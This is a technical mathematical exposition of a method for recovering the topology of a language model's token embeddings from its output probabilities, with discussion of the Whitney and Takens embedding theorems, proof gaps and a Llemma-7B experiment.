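If the researcher can read the probabilities directly from the transformer, Robinson, Dey and Kushner recommend collecting one response per prompt (r = 1), one token per response (m = 1) and a probability for every token in the vocabulary (ℓ = 32,016 for Llemma-7B). These are the settings of Option 3.

They say that no m is optimal in practice. The mathematics that inspired the method suggests that longer responses are better, but they advise keeping m as small as the theorem allows and compensating with a larger ℓ. The tokens of one response have to be generated one after another, while separate prompts can run in parallel. A larger ℓ adds computation later, when the researcher calculates the distances between tokens. Llemma-7B's vocabulary has about 512 million pairs, and each comparison involves 32,016 coordinates instead of 90, so they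 compared the three Options on only 200 tokens.

When the probabilities come straight from the model, a single response avoids sampling error only at the first position, although the paper says it does so altogether. At later positions, the probabilities are exact only for the text generated so far, and another run may generate different text, as it did for "cat". A researcher who wants m greater than 1 should therefore average over several responses or have the model always choose the most probable token. The second approach makes every response repeatable, but a tiny change in the probabilities can change which token is chosen and everything after it.

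### Varying a token inside a longer prompt

The token under study could also be part of a longer, otherwise fixed prompt, such as "I saw a … yesterday". Robinson, Dey and Kushner say that their theorem extends easily to such prompts, so the topology should still be recoverable. They expect the distances between the recovered points to change with the surrounding text, but are still studying how.

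Some change is likely, because context affects a model's internal geometry. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that in Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google, successive internal states followed straighter paths in natural text and grid tasks, but not consistently in question answering. A sentence about seeing something might separate animals from verbs more clearly than a start token alone. It might also hide distinctions that another sentence would bring out, such as the one between the two meanings of "monitor".

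*PTP* (2026), a method for reconstructing hidden prompts, also queries a model with every token on its own. It avoids longer combinations because they would require assumptions about word order and prompt structure that come from outside the model. The same objection applies here, since someone has to choose the sentence. Comparing the coordinates from several sentences would show how much this choice affects them.

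## How much data is enough: the embedding theorem

Algorithm 1 produces coordinates for any choice of m and ℓ, but too few coordinates will not preserve the topology. Two classical theorems give a sufficient number of readings for similar problems, and Robinson, Dey and Kushner built on both to get one for language models.

### Whitney's theorem

The position of a bead on a circular wire can be described by an angle θ. An instrument that records only cos θ shows 0.5 at both 60° and 300°, so that reading doesn't determine the angle. A different instrument would have the same problem, because any continuous reading that rises as the bead moves must fall again before the bead returns to its starting point.

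Suppose a second instrument records sin 2θ. It reads 0.87 at 60° and −0.87 at 300°, so it distinguishes those two angles. But plotted together, the two readings trace a figure eight, and both 90° and 270° give (0, 0), where the curve crosses itself. Slightly different instruments would move the crossing without removing it. Adding sin θ as a third reading separates the two strands at the crossing, because it is 1 at 90° and −1 at 270°. In three dimensions, two strands could still touch by accident, but almost any small change to the instruments would separate them.

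Hassler Whitney proved the general result in 1936. Sauer (2006) states it in *Attractor Reconstruction I*: for a smooth manifold of dimension d, the maps into 2d + 1 dimensions that embed it form an open and dense set. "Open" means that an embedding is still an embedding after any small enough change, and "dense" means that every map has an embedding arbitrarily close to it.

Sauer also sketches where the number 2d comes from. Cutting the circle into 100 equal arcs gives about 10,000 pairs of arcs. If a random map sends the circle into n dimensions, one for each reading, the chance that two given arcs overlap is roughly 1/100ⁿ. The expected number of overlaps is about 100 with one reading, 1 with two and 0.01 with three. With finer cuts, the number stays at about 1 for two readings but shrinks towards zero for three. For a shape of dimension d cut into pieces of size ε, the expected number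 is about ε^(n − 2d), which approaches zero as the pieces get smaller only if n is greater than 2d.

A particular map may need fewer readings. For example, cos θ and sin θ embed the circle in the plane. The theorem gives the number of readings at which a typical map is an embedding. For surfaces this number is five. In three dimensions, a surface can cross itself in ways that small changes do not remove. *Self-intersections*, a set of lecture notes, lists three kinds of these crossings.

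Casdagli, Sauer and Yorke (1991) extended the result from manifolds to any compact set, including fractals, if the number of readings exceeds twice the set's box-counting dimension. This dimension measures how quickly the number of boxes needed to cover the set grows as the boxes shrink.

### Takens's theorem

Whitney's theorem requires 2d + 1 different instruments. *Detecting strange attractors in turbulence* (Takens, 1981) showed that repeated readings from a single instrument can be enough. Takens was interested in experiments on a fluid between two cylinders, with the inner one rotating. The experimenters recorded one component of the fluid's velocity at one point, in one case 8,192 times. The fluid eventually settles into a limited set of states, called an attractor, and Takens wanted to find the attractor's shape from the velocity record alone.

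In his theorem, the states form a compact manifold M of dimension d, a smooth and reversible rule φ moves each state to the next, and a smooth function y gives the reading. For a generic pair (φ, y), the map

x → (y(x), y(φ(x)), y(φ(φ(x))), …),

with 2d + 1 readings in all, is an embedding of M. *On the regularity of time-delayed embeddings with self-intersections* (2025) gives the same condition as k > 2 dim M for k readings, and Huke (2006), in *Embedding Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, works through the proof in detail.

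The bead example shows why the theorem needs the word "generic". If the bead moves a quarter turn between readings of cos θ, the second reading is cos(θ + 90°) = −sin θ, and the two readings together determine the angle. If it moves a half turn, the readings alternate between cos θ and −cos θ, so those after the first add nothing. Sauer shows that no continuous instrument would work with a half turn. The difference between the readings at a point and at the opposite point changes sign as the bead goes halfway round, so it must be zero somewhere. The half turn swaps the two opposite points where it is zero, so they give the same readings forever.

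Robinson, Dey and Kushner could not apply Takens's theorem directly to a language model because the model's state is its whole context window. In Llemma-7B, the window consists of 4096 vectors of 4096 numbers each, so the space of all windows has 16,777,216 dimensions and the theorem would require 33,554,433 readings. Algorithm 1 needs far fewer because it restarts the model with a known prefix, which leaves only the last token unknown.

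### A language model as a shift

Let X be the latent space and n the length of the context window. The model is a function f that takes a window of n points in X and returns the next point. *Probing the Topology of the Space of Tokens with Structured Prompts* defines the shift of f as the function that updates the window, dropping the oldest point and adding the new one at the end:

(σf)(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = (x₂, …, xₙ, f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)).

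The measurement function g turns a point of X into ℓ recorded numbers, so it maps X to a space Y of dimension ℓ. Collecting m response tokens gives the map

A_m(f, g) = (g∘f, g∘f∘(σf), g∘f∘(σf)², …, g∘f∘(σf)^(m−1)),

where ∘ means that the function on the right acts first and the exponent counts how many times the shift acts.

Suppose each token is a single number and the context window holds three tokens. The model is f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₂ + x₃², and g records its output unchanged. The prompt is two zeros followed by b, the token under study.

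| Response token | Window | Output | b = 0.5 | b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, b) | b² | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | (0, b, b²) | b + b⁴ | 0.563 | −0.438 |
| 3 | (b, b², b + b⁴) | b² + (b + b⁴)² | 0.566 | 0.441 |

The first output does not distinguish 0.5 from −0.5. The second does, because b is still in the window but has moved to a position where f depends on it differently. Longer responses help because each pass of the model gives another measurement of the same prompt token.

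The toy model also breaks Takens's assumption that the shift is reversible. Its f ignores x₁, so x₁ cannot be recovered once it has dropped out of the window. Robinson, Dey and Kushner prove that, in general, the shift is reversible only if the output and the rest of the window together determine x₁. Their own theorem does not require the shift to be reversible.

### Theorem 1

The theorem uses the following quantities. The last column gives their values for Llemma-7B, with the first of the three measurement choices.

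| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| dim X | dimension of the latent space | 4096 |
| n | length of the context window | 4096 |
| d | dimension of the bounding manifold Z | 29 |
| ℓ | numbers recorded per response token | 3 |
| m | response tokens per prompt | 30 |

Let X and Y be smooth manifolds, with Y of dimension ℓ. Let Z be a submanifold of X of dimension d, and fix the first n − 1 points of the window, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁. Suppose that

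2d < m·min(ℓ, dim X) ≤ n·min(ℓ, dim X).

Then there is a residual set V of smooth functions from X to Y such that, for every g in V, there is a residual set U of smooth functions from Xⁿ to X with the following property. For every f in U, the map A_m(f, g), restricted to windows that start with x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ and end with a point of Z, is a smooth injective immersion of Z into Yᵐ.

"Injective" means that no two points of Z get the same coordinates. "Immersion" means that moving the token in any direction changes the coordinates at a nonzero rate. The figure eight is an immersion of the circle but isn't injective. If Z is also compact, an injective immersion is automatically an embedding. Compactness rules out shapes such as an open-ended curve whose end approaches its own middle, which is injective but has the wrong topology. An embedding of Z also embeds anything inside it, including the token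 subspace.

The minimum appears because g can only record information that is in the model's output. A point of X has dim X coordinates, so even 32,016 recorded probabilities count as only 4096 for Llemma-7B. If the researcher records only three probabilities, the count is three.

The right-hand inequality amounts to m ≤ n. The proof requires the prompt token to be in the window, where it starts in the last position, moves one place to the left with each pass and drops out after n passes. Longer responses are not harmful, though, because extra coordinates cannot merge two tokens that the earlier ones have separated. In effect, some m no larger than n must satisfy the left-hand inequality. A researcher who records a single number per response token from Llemma-7B could meet this requirement for any d below 2048.

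### The count for Llemma-7B

Robinson, Dey and Kushner took 14 as the highest dimension of any part of Llemma-7B's token subspace. A theorem on stratified shapes shows that such a shape fits into a space of 2 × 14 + 1 = 29 dimensions, so they set d = 29 (the preprint used 28). The responses must therefore supply more than 2d = 58 numbers per token, and all three measurement choices do.

| Choice | m | ℓ | m·min(ℓ, 4096) | n·min(ℓ, 4096) |
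|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: top three probabilities | 30 | 3 | 90 | 12,288 |
| 2: all probabilities, aggregated | 30 | 32,016 | 122,880 | 16,777,216 |
| 3: all probabilities, first position | 1 | 32,016 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |

The first choice collects 50% more numbers than necessary. With ℓ = 3, the smallest sufficient m is 20, because 19 × 3 = 57 is too few and 20 × 3 = 60 is enough. Using m = 20 would have reduced the number of generated tokens from 960,480 to 640,320. For other values of ℓ, the shortest responses that satisfy the condition are as follows.

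| Numbers recorded per response token (ℓ) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 29 | 30 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least number of response tokens (m) | 59 | 30 | 20 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The requirement may be about twice as high as necessary, because the argument doubles the dimension twice, from 14 to 29 and then from 29 to 59. The 1991 theorem by Casdagli and colleagues applies directly to compact sets, without a bounding manifold. If Theorem 1 could be extended in the same way, 29 numbers per token would be enough, and ten response tokens with three probabilities each would supply them. Robinson, Dey and Kushner do not attempt this extension.

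However, the count assumes exact probabilities. Eftekhari, Yap and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilizing Embedology*, point out that Takens's theorem guarantees that distinct states stay distinct but does not describe the quality of the reconstruction. The same is true of Theorem 1. Two tokens that are far apart in the latent space could receive coordinates that differ only in the tenth decimal place, and the map would still be an embedding. Even a small error in the estimated probabilities would then hide the difference. The guarantee therefore starts at fifty-nine for perfect data, and noisy data may well need more.

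### How the proof works

The proof relies on transversality, the idea that shapes in general position meet only as much as their dimensions require. Two lines in a plane usually cross, and shifting one slightly moves the crossing point without removing it. In three-dimensional space, two lines usually miss each other, and if they do meet, almost any slight shift separates them. Formally, two shapes are transverse if, at every point where they meet, their directions together span the surrounding space. Two lines have at most two directions between them, too few to span three-dimensional space, so lines in that space are transverse only if they don't meet.

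A theorem by René Thom states that generic smooth maps are transverse to any given shape. This suggests a way to prove that a generic map avoids a particular failure. One describes the failure by a set of equations and checks that the number of independent equations exceeds the number of dimensions in which the map's input can vary.

Robinson, Dey and Kushner begin with the simplest measurement, in which g records each point of X in full. Let D be the dimension of X. The derivative of the first output with respect to the prompt token is a D × D matrix, A. The second output depends on the prompt token both directly, because the token is still in the window, and through the first output, which is now in the window too. By the chain rule, its derivative is B + CA, where B is the direct contribution and C is the derivative of the second output with respect to the first. CA is zero along every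 direction where A is zero, so the derivatives of both outputs are zero along a direction exactly when A and B are.

One output isn't enough for an immersion when the token can move in all D dimensions. A square matrix flattens a direction wherever its determinant is zero. That is only one equation, so the token may well satisfy it somewhere. In the toy model, A is 2b, which is zero at b = 0. With two outputs, flattening a direction requires at least D + 1 independent equations to hold at once, which is more than the token's D dimensions, so a generic model never does it. In the toy model, the second output still changes at b = 0, at rate 1.

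The next step is injectivity, which fails if two different prompt tokens collide, meaning that all their outputs agree. A pair of tokens has 2D degrees of freedom, and each output contributes D equations. Two outputs give 2D equations, which may leave isolated collisions. Three give 3D equations, which are too many for any pair of different tokens to satisfy in a generic model.

The last step adds Z and the measurement function. Two tokens in Z together have only 2d degrees of freedom, and each response token now contributes min(ℓ, D) equations instead of D. Collisions generically disappear once m·min(ℓ, D) exceeds 2d, which is the condition in the theorem.

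The counting is convincing, but the published proof has gaps. Its injectivity step applies transversality to triples of outputs as though the three could vary independently, but the same f produces all of them. The proof then keeps every f that is the first member of some good triple, even though f may not generate the other two members. Takens had a similar difficulty because all his readings come from one function y. He treated states that soon repeat as a special case, then altered y separately near each of the successive states. The same repair seems possible here. The prompt token occupies a different position in each successive window, so one can usually alter f near one window without affecting the others. Special cases, such as a prompt that repeats one token throughout, would again need separate treatment.

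The final step has a smaller gap of the same kind, because it relies without proof on a product of full-rank matrices having full rank. This can fail, since the row (1, 0) times the column (0, 1) is zero. A dimension count again suggests that the gap is harmless. With the first measurement choice, the derivative on Z is a 90 × 29 matrix, which loses rank only if at least 62 independent equations hold, and Z has only 29 dimensions. The theorem is probably true, but the proof is closer to a sketch than to a complete argument.

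### Choosing the measurement before the model

Theorem 1 fixes the measurement g first, and the set of models f for which g works depends on that choice. The theorem has to exclude some choices of g, because a g that always recorded the number 7 would give every token the same coordinates whatever the model. It also has to exclude some models, because no measurement can recover anything from a model that ignores its prompt.

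Proofs in the tradition of Takens usually fix the system and vary the measurement. *Delay embedding of periodic orbits using a fixed observation function* (2017) instead fixes the measurement and perturbs the system, but proves its result only for a single periodic orbit. Theorem 1 is closer to this second approach, because the model varies once g is fixed.

A researcher who studies an existing model works in the opposite order, starting with the model and then deciding what to record. Robinson, Dey and Kushner acknowledge this mismatch but argue that token probabilities are an especially good choice of g because the model computes them internally. When g records the whole output unchanged, the transversality condition on g holds automatically.

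The mismatch seems less serious than they suggest, at least when Z is compact. In that case, an embedding remains an embedding under small enough changes to f and g, so the pairs (f, g) that work form an open set. By Theorem 1, this set is also dense. The Kuratowski–Ulam theorem, a standard result in topology, then implies that for a generic f, a generic g works. Researchers also choose f first and then g, but this still leaves open whether any particular trained model is generic.

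### Responses of a single token

Two of the three measurement choices do not quite match the theorem or its proof. The article does not discuss either mismatch, and the journal's page shows no correction.

The first concerns the third measurement choice, which records all 32,016 probabilities at one position. The proof, as written, doesn't cover this choice. It relies on the claim that the theorem's hypotheses force m to be at least 3, and then uses the lemma about three outputs. But with m = 1, ℓ = 32,016 and d = 29, the condition becomes 58 < 4096 ≤ 16,777,216, which is true. The claim would be correct if Z were the whole latent space, since 2D < m·min(ℓ, D) is impossible for m = 1 or 2. The lemmas are stated for that case, which may be how the mistake arose. The claim would also be correct if ℓ were no larger than d, as in the first measurement choice.

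With m = 1, the map is g(f(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, z)), where everything except z is fixed. As f ranges over all smooth functions, the map from z to the model's output ranges over all smooth maps from Z to X. The latent space has 4096 dimensions, far more than 58, so by Whitney's theorem the first output alone embeds Z in X for a generic f.

We still need to check that g doesn't map two different internal vectors to the same probabilities. This happens only if every token's score differs by the same constant between the two vectors. A researcher with the weights can test whether the fixed matrix that produces the scores allows this, and most matrices of its size do not.

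The third choice has stronger theoretical support than the other two because it needs neither repeated passes through the model nor the incomplete parts of the proof. Some related empirical evidence also suggests that one position can carry most of the information. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the dimension of the sequence of next-token distributions that a model produces over a text, using either single vectors of log-probabilities or stacks of several consecutive ones. The difference between the estimates was negligible after accounting for the extra noise in the stacks. However, that dimension describes how the distributions change over a text, not the shape of the token subspace.

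### Aggregating the positions

The second choice aggregates its probabilities over 30 positions, but the published check of the condition uses m = 30, as if the researcher had kept all 30 lists of probabilities. Theorem 1 concerns the full list of measurements, A_m(f, g), with each position separate. Aggregating these measurements afterward can give two tokens the same values even if their full lists differ.

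In the toy model, the token b = 0 has outputs 0, 0 and 0, while b = −0.329 has outputs of about 0.11, −0.32 and 0.21. The lists differ, but both add up to zero. A single number is a much more severe reduction than 32,016 aggregated probabilities, and a pair of tokens in Z has only 58 dimensions in which they could collide.

The second choice still appears safe if aggregating means adding or averaging. Altering f near the last of the 30 windows changes only the last term of the sum, but can change it in as many as 4096 independent directions. Since 4096 is well above 58, a generic model should give different sums for different tokens. The number to compare with 58 is therefore 4096, as for a single position, rather than the 122,880 that the published check implies.

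## Where a real language model departs from the theorem

Theorem 1 concerns a typical smooth function on a continuous shape. Llemma-7B is one particular trained model with 32,016 separate input points, and it adds a specific token to its context window after every step.

### Typical models and trained models

Nobody has shown that Llemma-7B, or any other trained model, belongs to the residual set for which Theorem 1 holds. A "generic" property, meaning one that holds on a residual set, can even have probability zero. For example, we can cover all the fractions on the number line with open intervals of total length 1, then with intervals of total length 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The numbers that lie in every one of these covers form a residual set of total length zero, so a randomly chosen number has probability zero of being in it.

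The architecture is a further obstacle because the residual set could miss every transformer. Llemma-7B has about seven billion parameters, while the space of all smooth functions has infinitely many dimensions. A set can be open and dense and still miss a lower-dimensional subset entirely, as a plane with one line removed misses every point of that line.

Giorgos Nikolaou and colleagues avoid both obstacles in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* by working with the transformer's own parameters. They prove that different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states at the last token. For any two prompts, the squared distance between these states is an analytic function of the parameters, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. To rule out the first case, they construct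 one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts, by making the model attend to the first token at which the prompts differ. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, a randomly initialized model separates all of them with probability one. This remains true after training by gradient descent, because a training step cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero.

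They also looked for collisions in trained models and found none among 100,000 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between final states was 0.62, compared with a collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. In another experiment, which closely resembles Algorithm 1, they appended every token in the vocabulary to each of ten prompts and compared the resulting states. They found no collisions among the roughly 343 billion pairs this produced in Gemma3-1B.

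The proof idealizes training. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends it to smooth versions of common optimizers such as Adam, but explicitly excludes clipping and low-precision updates, which are routine. Its tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models found no collisions at full precision or with internal states rounded to 8 bits, and a modest number with states rounded to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with 4-bit weights. The two 4-bit results are compatible because rounding the weights produces a slightly different model, whereas rounding the states can make two different states identical.

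These results make it very likely that Llemma-7B gives each of its 32,016 tokens a different internal state. They don't show that the model embeds a manifold, because the argument adds up the probabilities of one zero-probability event for each pair of inputs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) extends the argument to countably infinite sets of inputs, for models at initialization, but a manifold has uncountably many points. Uncountably many events of probability zero can together have probability one, just as a dart always lands somewhere although its chance of hitting any given point is zero.

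### What a finite set of tokens can preserve

Any two sets of 32,016 separate points are homeomorphic, so the recovery claim is meaningful only for the bounding manifold, which the tokens don't determine. For example, a smooth curve that bends sharply enough can pass through all 32,016 points, which would make the bounding manifold one-dimensional.

The theorem does supply something more useful than topology if one accepts a reasonably flat bounding manifold. Let F be the map from the manifold Z to the recovered coordinates. When Z is compact and F is a smooth embedding, there are positive constants a and b such that, for all points x and y in Z,

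a·|x − y| ≤ |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ b·|x − y|.

F is injective, so the ratio of the two distances is nonzero for distinct points. F is also an immersion, so the ratio does not approach zero as the points approach each other. By compactness, the ratio then has a positive minimum and a finite maximum.

This limits how much the count of neighbours can change. If N(r) tokens lie within distance r of a token in the hidden table, then the count at distance r in the recovered coordinates is between N(r/b) and N(r/a). The plot of log count against log radius therefore shifts sideways by an amount between log a and log b. If the true slope is n, the slope measured between radii r₁ and r₂ must lie between

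n·(1 − log(b/a) / log(r₂/r₁)) and n·(1 + log(b/a) / log(r₂/r₁)).

This guarantee is tight only if the radii span a wide range, which they don't in high dimensions. Suppose the tokens have dimension 10 and the researcher fits the slope from the 10th neighbour out to the last of 32,016 tokens. The count grows by a factor of 3,202, but the radius grows only by the tenth root of that, or 2.24. The following table shows the range of slopes this guarantees, and how many tokens would be needed to guarantee a slope between 9 and 11.

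| Distortion (b/a) | Guaranteed range of slopes, 32,016 tokens | Tokens needed for 9 to 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.8 to 11.2 | about 140,000 |
| 1.5 | 5.0 to 15.0 | about 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2 | 1.4 to 18.6 | about 10³¹ |

Results should usually be better than this worst case, because F is nearly linear close to a token. A linear map turns balls into ellipsoids, whose volume still grows as the nth power of the radius. Distortion changes the slope only if it varies between the smaller and larger radii.

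Stretching some directions more than others causes a different problem. On the dotted strip of paper, the slope was 2 for the first 3,142 dots around a point. If the map makes the strip ten times narrower without changing its length, only the first 314 dots show a slope of 2. If it makes the strip a thousand times narrower, only the first three do, which is too few to detect the second dimension. The narrow strip is still homeomorphic to the original, so a model whose responses barely depend on the fiber directions could satisfy the theorem and still give coordinates in which only the base is visible.

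Eftekhari and colleagues studied when a Takens-style reconstruction keeps a and b close together. Their condition requires more readings for a shape with a high dimension, a large volume or a small reach. It also depends on how predictable the system is, with extra readings continuing to improve the reconstruction of a predictable system but soon ceasing to help with a very unpredictable one. *Stable Takens' Embeddings for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2010) gives a simple example of a predictable system, in which points move around a circle. As the number of readings rose from 3 to 400, the map came close to preserving the distance between two points on opposite sides of the circle.

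No comparable result exists for language models. Robinson, Dey and Kushner suggest that stricter conditions on the derivatives of f and g might make it possible to recover distances approximately, but they don't state them.

### Feeding back a token instead of a vector

In Theorem 1, the model's output goes back into the context window as a point in the latent space. Real software instead chooses a token and inserts its embedding. Robinson and colleagues describe this process in the appendix to *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* and note that it is typically not a function, because the token is drawn at random.

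The discrepancy affects only responses longer than one token, so the third measurement choice avoids it.

Greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable token, removes the randomness but introduces jumps. Suppose the prompt vector moves in a straight line from "cat" to "dog" as t goes from 0 to 1, and the model gives "sat" a probability of 0.6 − 0.2t and "while" a probability of 0.4 + 0.2t at the first position. For simplicity, suppose also that the same token is most probable at the second position in either case, with a probability of 0.70 after "sat" and 0.40 after "while" for every t. The greedy choice switches from "sat" to "while" at t = 0.5, so the largest probability at the second position drops abruptly from 0.70 to 0.40.

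| t | Probability of "sat" | Second position, greedy | Second position, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.580 |
| 0.49 | 0.502 | 0.70 | 0.551 |
| 0.51 | 0.498 | 0.40 | 0.549 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.520 |

Under greedy decoding, the second number drops from 0.70 to 0.40 as t passes 0.5. This jump may split a connected shape in two. No constant b can bound the stretching across the split, and two neighbouring tokens on opposite sides of it can land far apart. A 30-token response contains 29 choices that affect later positions, and each can produce its own splits.

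The averaged column weights the two continuations by their probabilities. In general, the averaged probability of token j at the second position is

P₂(j) = Σᵢ p(i)·q(j | i),

where p(i) is the probability that token i comes first and q(j | i) is the probability that j follows it. Both vary smoothly with the prompt vector, so the sum does too. Later positions work the same way, with a sum over every possible text in between. For the thirtieth position that means 32,016²⁹ texts, more than 10¹³⁰, so in practice a researcher can only estimate the average from random responses.

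Strictly speaking, Theorem 1 covers neither version. The averages form a smooth map from Z to the recovered coordinates, so the shape isn't torn and Whitney's theorem can be used instead, but this again raises the question of whether a trained model is typical. The first measurement choice has a milder problem. Its measurement function is continuous but not smooth, because sorting the probabilities by size creates a kink wherever two of them tie.

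A better remedy may be to append the same fixed text to every prompt and read the probabilities at each position of that text. The token under study would still influence every reading, and with no random draws, the readings would be smooth functions of its vector. This should also take less computation than generating a response, because a transformer processes all positions of a known text in one pass. The method requires access to the probabilities, and Robinson, Dey and Kushner did not try it.

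### How many dimensions the bounding manifold needs

The theorem requires more than 2d numbers per token, so the choice of d determines the size of the experiment. *Probing the Topology of the Space of Tokens with Structured Prompts* uses d = 29 for Llemma-7B. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, which shares two of its authors, gives 4096 as the median dimension at small radii and describes the small-radius figures as the most stringent estimates of d. Using 4096 instead of 29 raises the requirement from more than 58 numbers per token to more than 8192.

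| d | Origin of the value | Response tokens with three probabilities each | Response tokens with all probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | highest dimension of any part, according to the 2024 estimates | 10 | 1 |
| 29 | flat space that can hold such a shape | 20 | 1 |
| 44 | limit for 30 response tokens with three probabilities each | 30 | 1 |
| 2,047 | limit for one full list of probabilities | 1,365 | 1 |
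| 4,096 | small-radius median | 2,731 | 3 |

At d = 4096, the first measurement choice would require generating about 87 million tokens for the whole vocabulary, 91 times as many as Robinson, Dey and Kushner collected. The third would require probabilities from three positions instead of one.

There are three reasons to use the larger-radius dimension. First, the value 4096 appears to be the estimator's maximum rather than a count of directions. Second, d is the dimension of a shape that the researcher assumes, and a simple shape that passes through the tokens is as legitimate as a complicated one. Third, Robinson, Dey and Kushner interpret the fiber as mostly noise and model uncertainty, so losing it would do little harm if they are right.

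This case has a weak point, because the theorem's guarantee covers only points inside Z. If the fiber directions are real, a base of 10 or so dimensions does not contain the tokens, and two tokens above the same point of the base could receive the same coordinates without contradicting the theorem. A shape that has to contain every token also requires the maximum dimension rather than the median, and the published quartiles don't give the maximum. By the argument that turns 14 into 29, the 90 numbers of the first measurement choice suffice only if no part of the token subspace has more than 21 dimensions.

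The larger-radius dimension is the better estimate of the tokens' arrangement, but 29 is not a safe upper limit for d. The dispute hardly matters when all the probabilities are available. The full list from one position covers every d up to 2,047, and the lists from three positions cover even d = 4,096. That value requires no assumption about the tokens' shape, since a large enough ball in the latent space contains them all. A researcher with this access could append two fixed tokens to each prompt and read all three positions with modest extra effort. With only three probabilities per position, the experiment depends heavily on the low estimate of d.

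### When every token of the prompt varies

Theorem 1 varies a single token. Theorem 2 in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* extends it to prompts in which every token varies. Let w be the length of the context window, D the dimension of the latent space and m the number of response tokens. If

2wd/D < m ≤ w,

then, according to the theorem, a generic transformer embeds the space of all w-token prompts in its output. A suitable m exists whenever 2d is less than D. Robinson and colleagues checked the conditions for four models, using the median dimensions at small and larger radii.

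| Model | w | D | d, small radii | Least m | Satisfied? | d, larger radii | Least m | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,024 | 768 | 389 | 1,038 | no | 14 | 38 | yes |
| Llemma-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,193 | no | 11 | 23 | yes |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 48 | 97 | yes | 6 | 13 | yes |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 108 | 217 | yes | 5 | 11 | yes |

GPT-2 narrowly misses the small-radius condition, which any d below 384 would satisfy. Using third quartiles instead of medians doesn't change any of the eight answers. But the conditions assume that each response token supplies D numbers. With only three probabilities per token and d = 11, Llemma-7B would need more than 30,000 response tokens, and the limit is 4,096.

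The oldest token leaves the window after the first output. The published proof doesn't account for this when it substitutes wd for d in Theorem 1, an extension described there as easy. If two prompts differ only in their oldest token, only the first output can distinguish them, however long the response is. Once their first outputs agree, their windows are identical, so all later outputs agree as well.

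An example shows that such collisions can be unavoidable. Suppose tokens are points on a circle, so d = 1, the latent space has three dimensions, and the window holds two tokens. The theorem's conditions allow m = 2. For each value of the second token, the first output traces a closed loop in the latent space as the first token goes around the circle. Suppose also that this loop is unknotted for one value of the second token and knotted for another. Somewhere between those values, a generic loop must pass through itself, so two different prompts give identical responses. A small change to the model moves the crossing but cannot remove it, so the failure occurs for an open set of models.

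In general, pairs of prompts that differ only in the oldest token have (w + 1)d degrees of freedom, and requiring their first outputs to agree imposes D equations. Collisions can therefore persist whenever (w + 1)d is at least D. In all four models w + 1 exceeds D, so this condition holds for any d of 1 or more, and Theorem 2 appears to be false as stated. It should be possible to repair the theorem for prompts shorter than the window. If k tokens vary and none of them leaves the window before the last output, a similar count gives the condition m > 2kd/D. With 1,000 varying tokens and d = 11, Llemma-7B would need six response tokens. These collisions do not conflict with the results of Nikolaou and colleagues, because the colliding prompts involve points of the continuous shape that need not be actual tokens.

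Robinson and colleagues use Theorem 2 to argue that singularities, the points where the token subspace is not a manifold, also appear in the model's output. The inference is correct wherever an embedding exists. For example, if a disc with a loop of wire attached is embedded in the space of responses, the responses also contain a point where a line meets a disc. They add that longer prompts don't remove singularities, relying on a lemma that if X and X × Y are manifolds, then Y is one too. The lemma holds for smooth shapes inside a flat space, which is the case that matters here, but it is false for topological spaces in general. R. H. Bing constructed a space that is not a manifold, although its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space.

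The further claim, that singular tokens make responses unstable, does not follow. A transformer is continuous even at a singular point, so a small movement of the input vector still produces a small change in the probabilities. Instability in practice would mean a steep change, which depends on the constant b near the token, and b can be large or small whether the shape there is smooth or singular. One could test the claim by replacing tokens with their nearest neighbours in the embedding table and comparing how much the probabilities change per unit of distance for tokens that failed the manifold test and for those that passed.

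## The test on Llemma-7B

Trained models depart from the theorem's assumptions, so only an experiment can show whether the recovery works in practice. *Probing the Topology of the Space of Tokens with Structured Prompts* reports the only published one. Robinson, Dey and Kushner used Llemma-7B because its embedding table is public and the 2024 study had already estimated the local dimension at each of its tokens. The vocabulary is also small enough to prompt in full, and the model runs on an ordinary computer.

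### Design

Running Algorithm 1 on all 32,016 tokens took 13 hours on a MacBook M3, or about 1.5 seconds per token. Estimating the dimensions by counting neighbours took another 3 hours on a Core i7-3820, a desktop processor from 2012.

For Options 2 and 3, they read the probabilities directly from the transformer. Option 2 aggregates all the probabilities over 30 positions, and Option 3 uses all the probabilities at the first position. The article is less explicit about Option 1, which uses the three largest probabilities at each of 30 positions, but it states that no part of the experiment estimated probabilities by sampling text.

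Robinson, Dey and Kushner used Option 1 for the whole vocabulary and compared all three Options on a sample of 200 tokens, because the other two give much longer vectors. They drew 100 tokens at random from the full vocabulary and 100 at random from those whose known dimension is below 5. Such tokens are rare, so a plain random sample would have contained few of them.

The article does not say whether each sampled token's neighbours come from the whole vocabulary or only from the sample. If they come only from the sample, each estimate would use at most 199 neighbours. That is very few for this model, since the 2024 study discarded the nearest 100 or so.

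### Recovering the base dimension

All three Options distinguished the two groups in the sample, giving lower dimensions to the tokens known to have low dimensions. But the estimates were biased and more spread out than those from the original table. The Options differed little, and Robinson, Dey and Kushner conclude that the choice between them is not critical for accuracy. Their plot makes the size of the errors hard to judge, because it compares the recovered dimensions of 200 tokens with the original dimensions of all 32,016.

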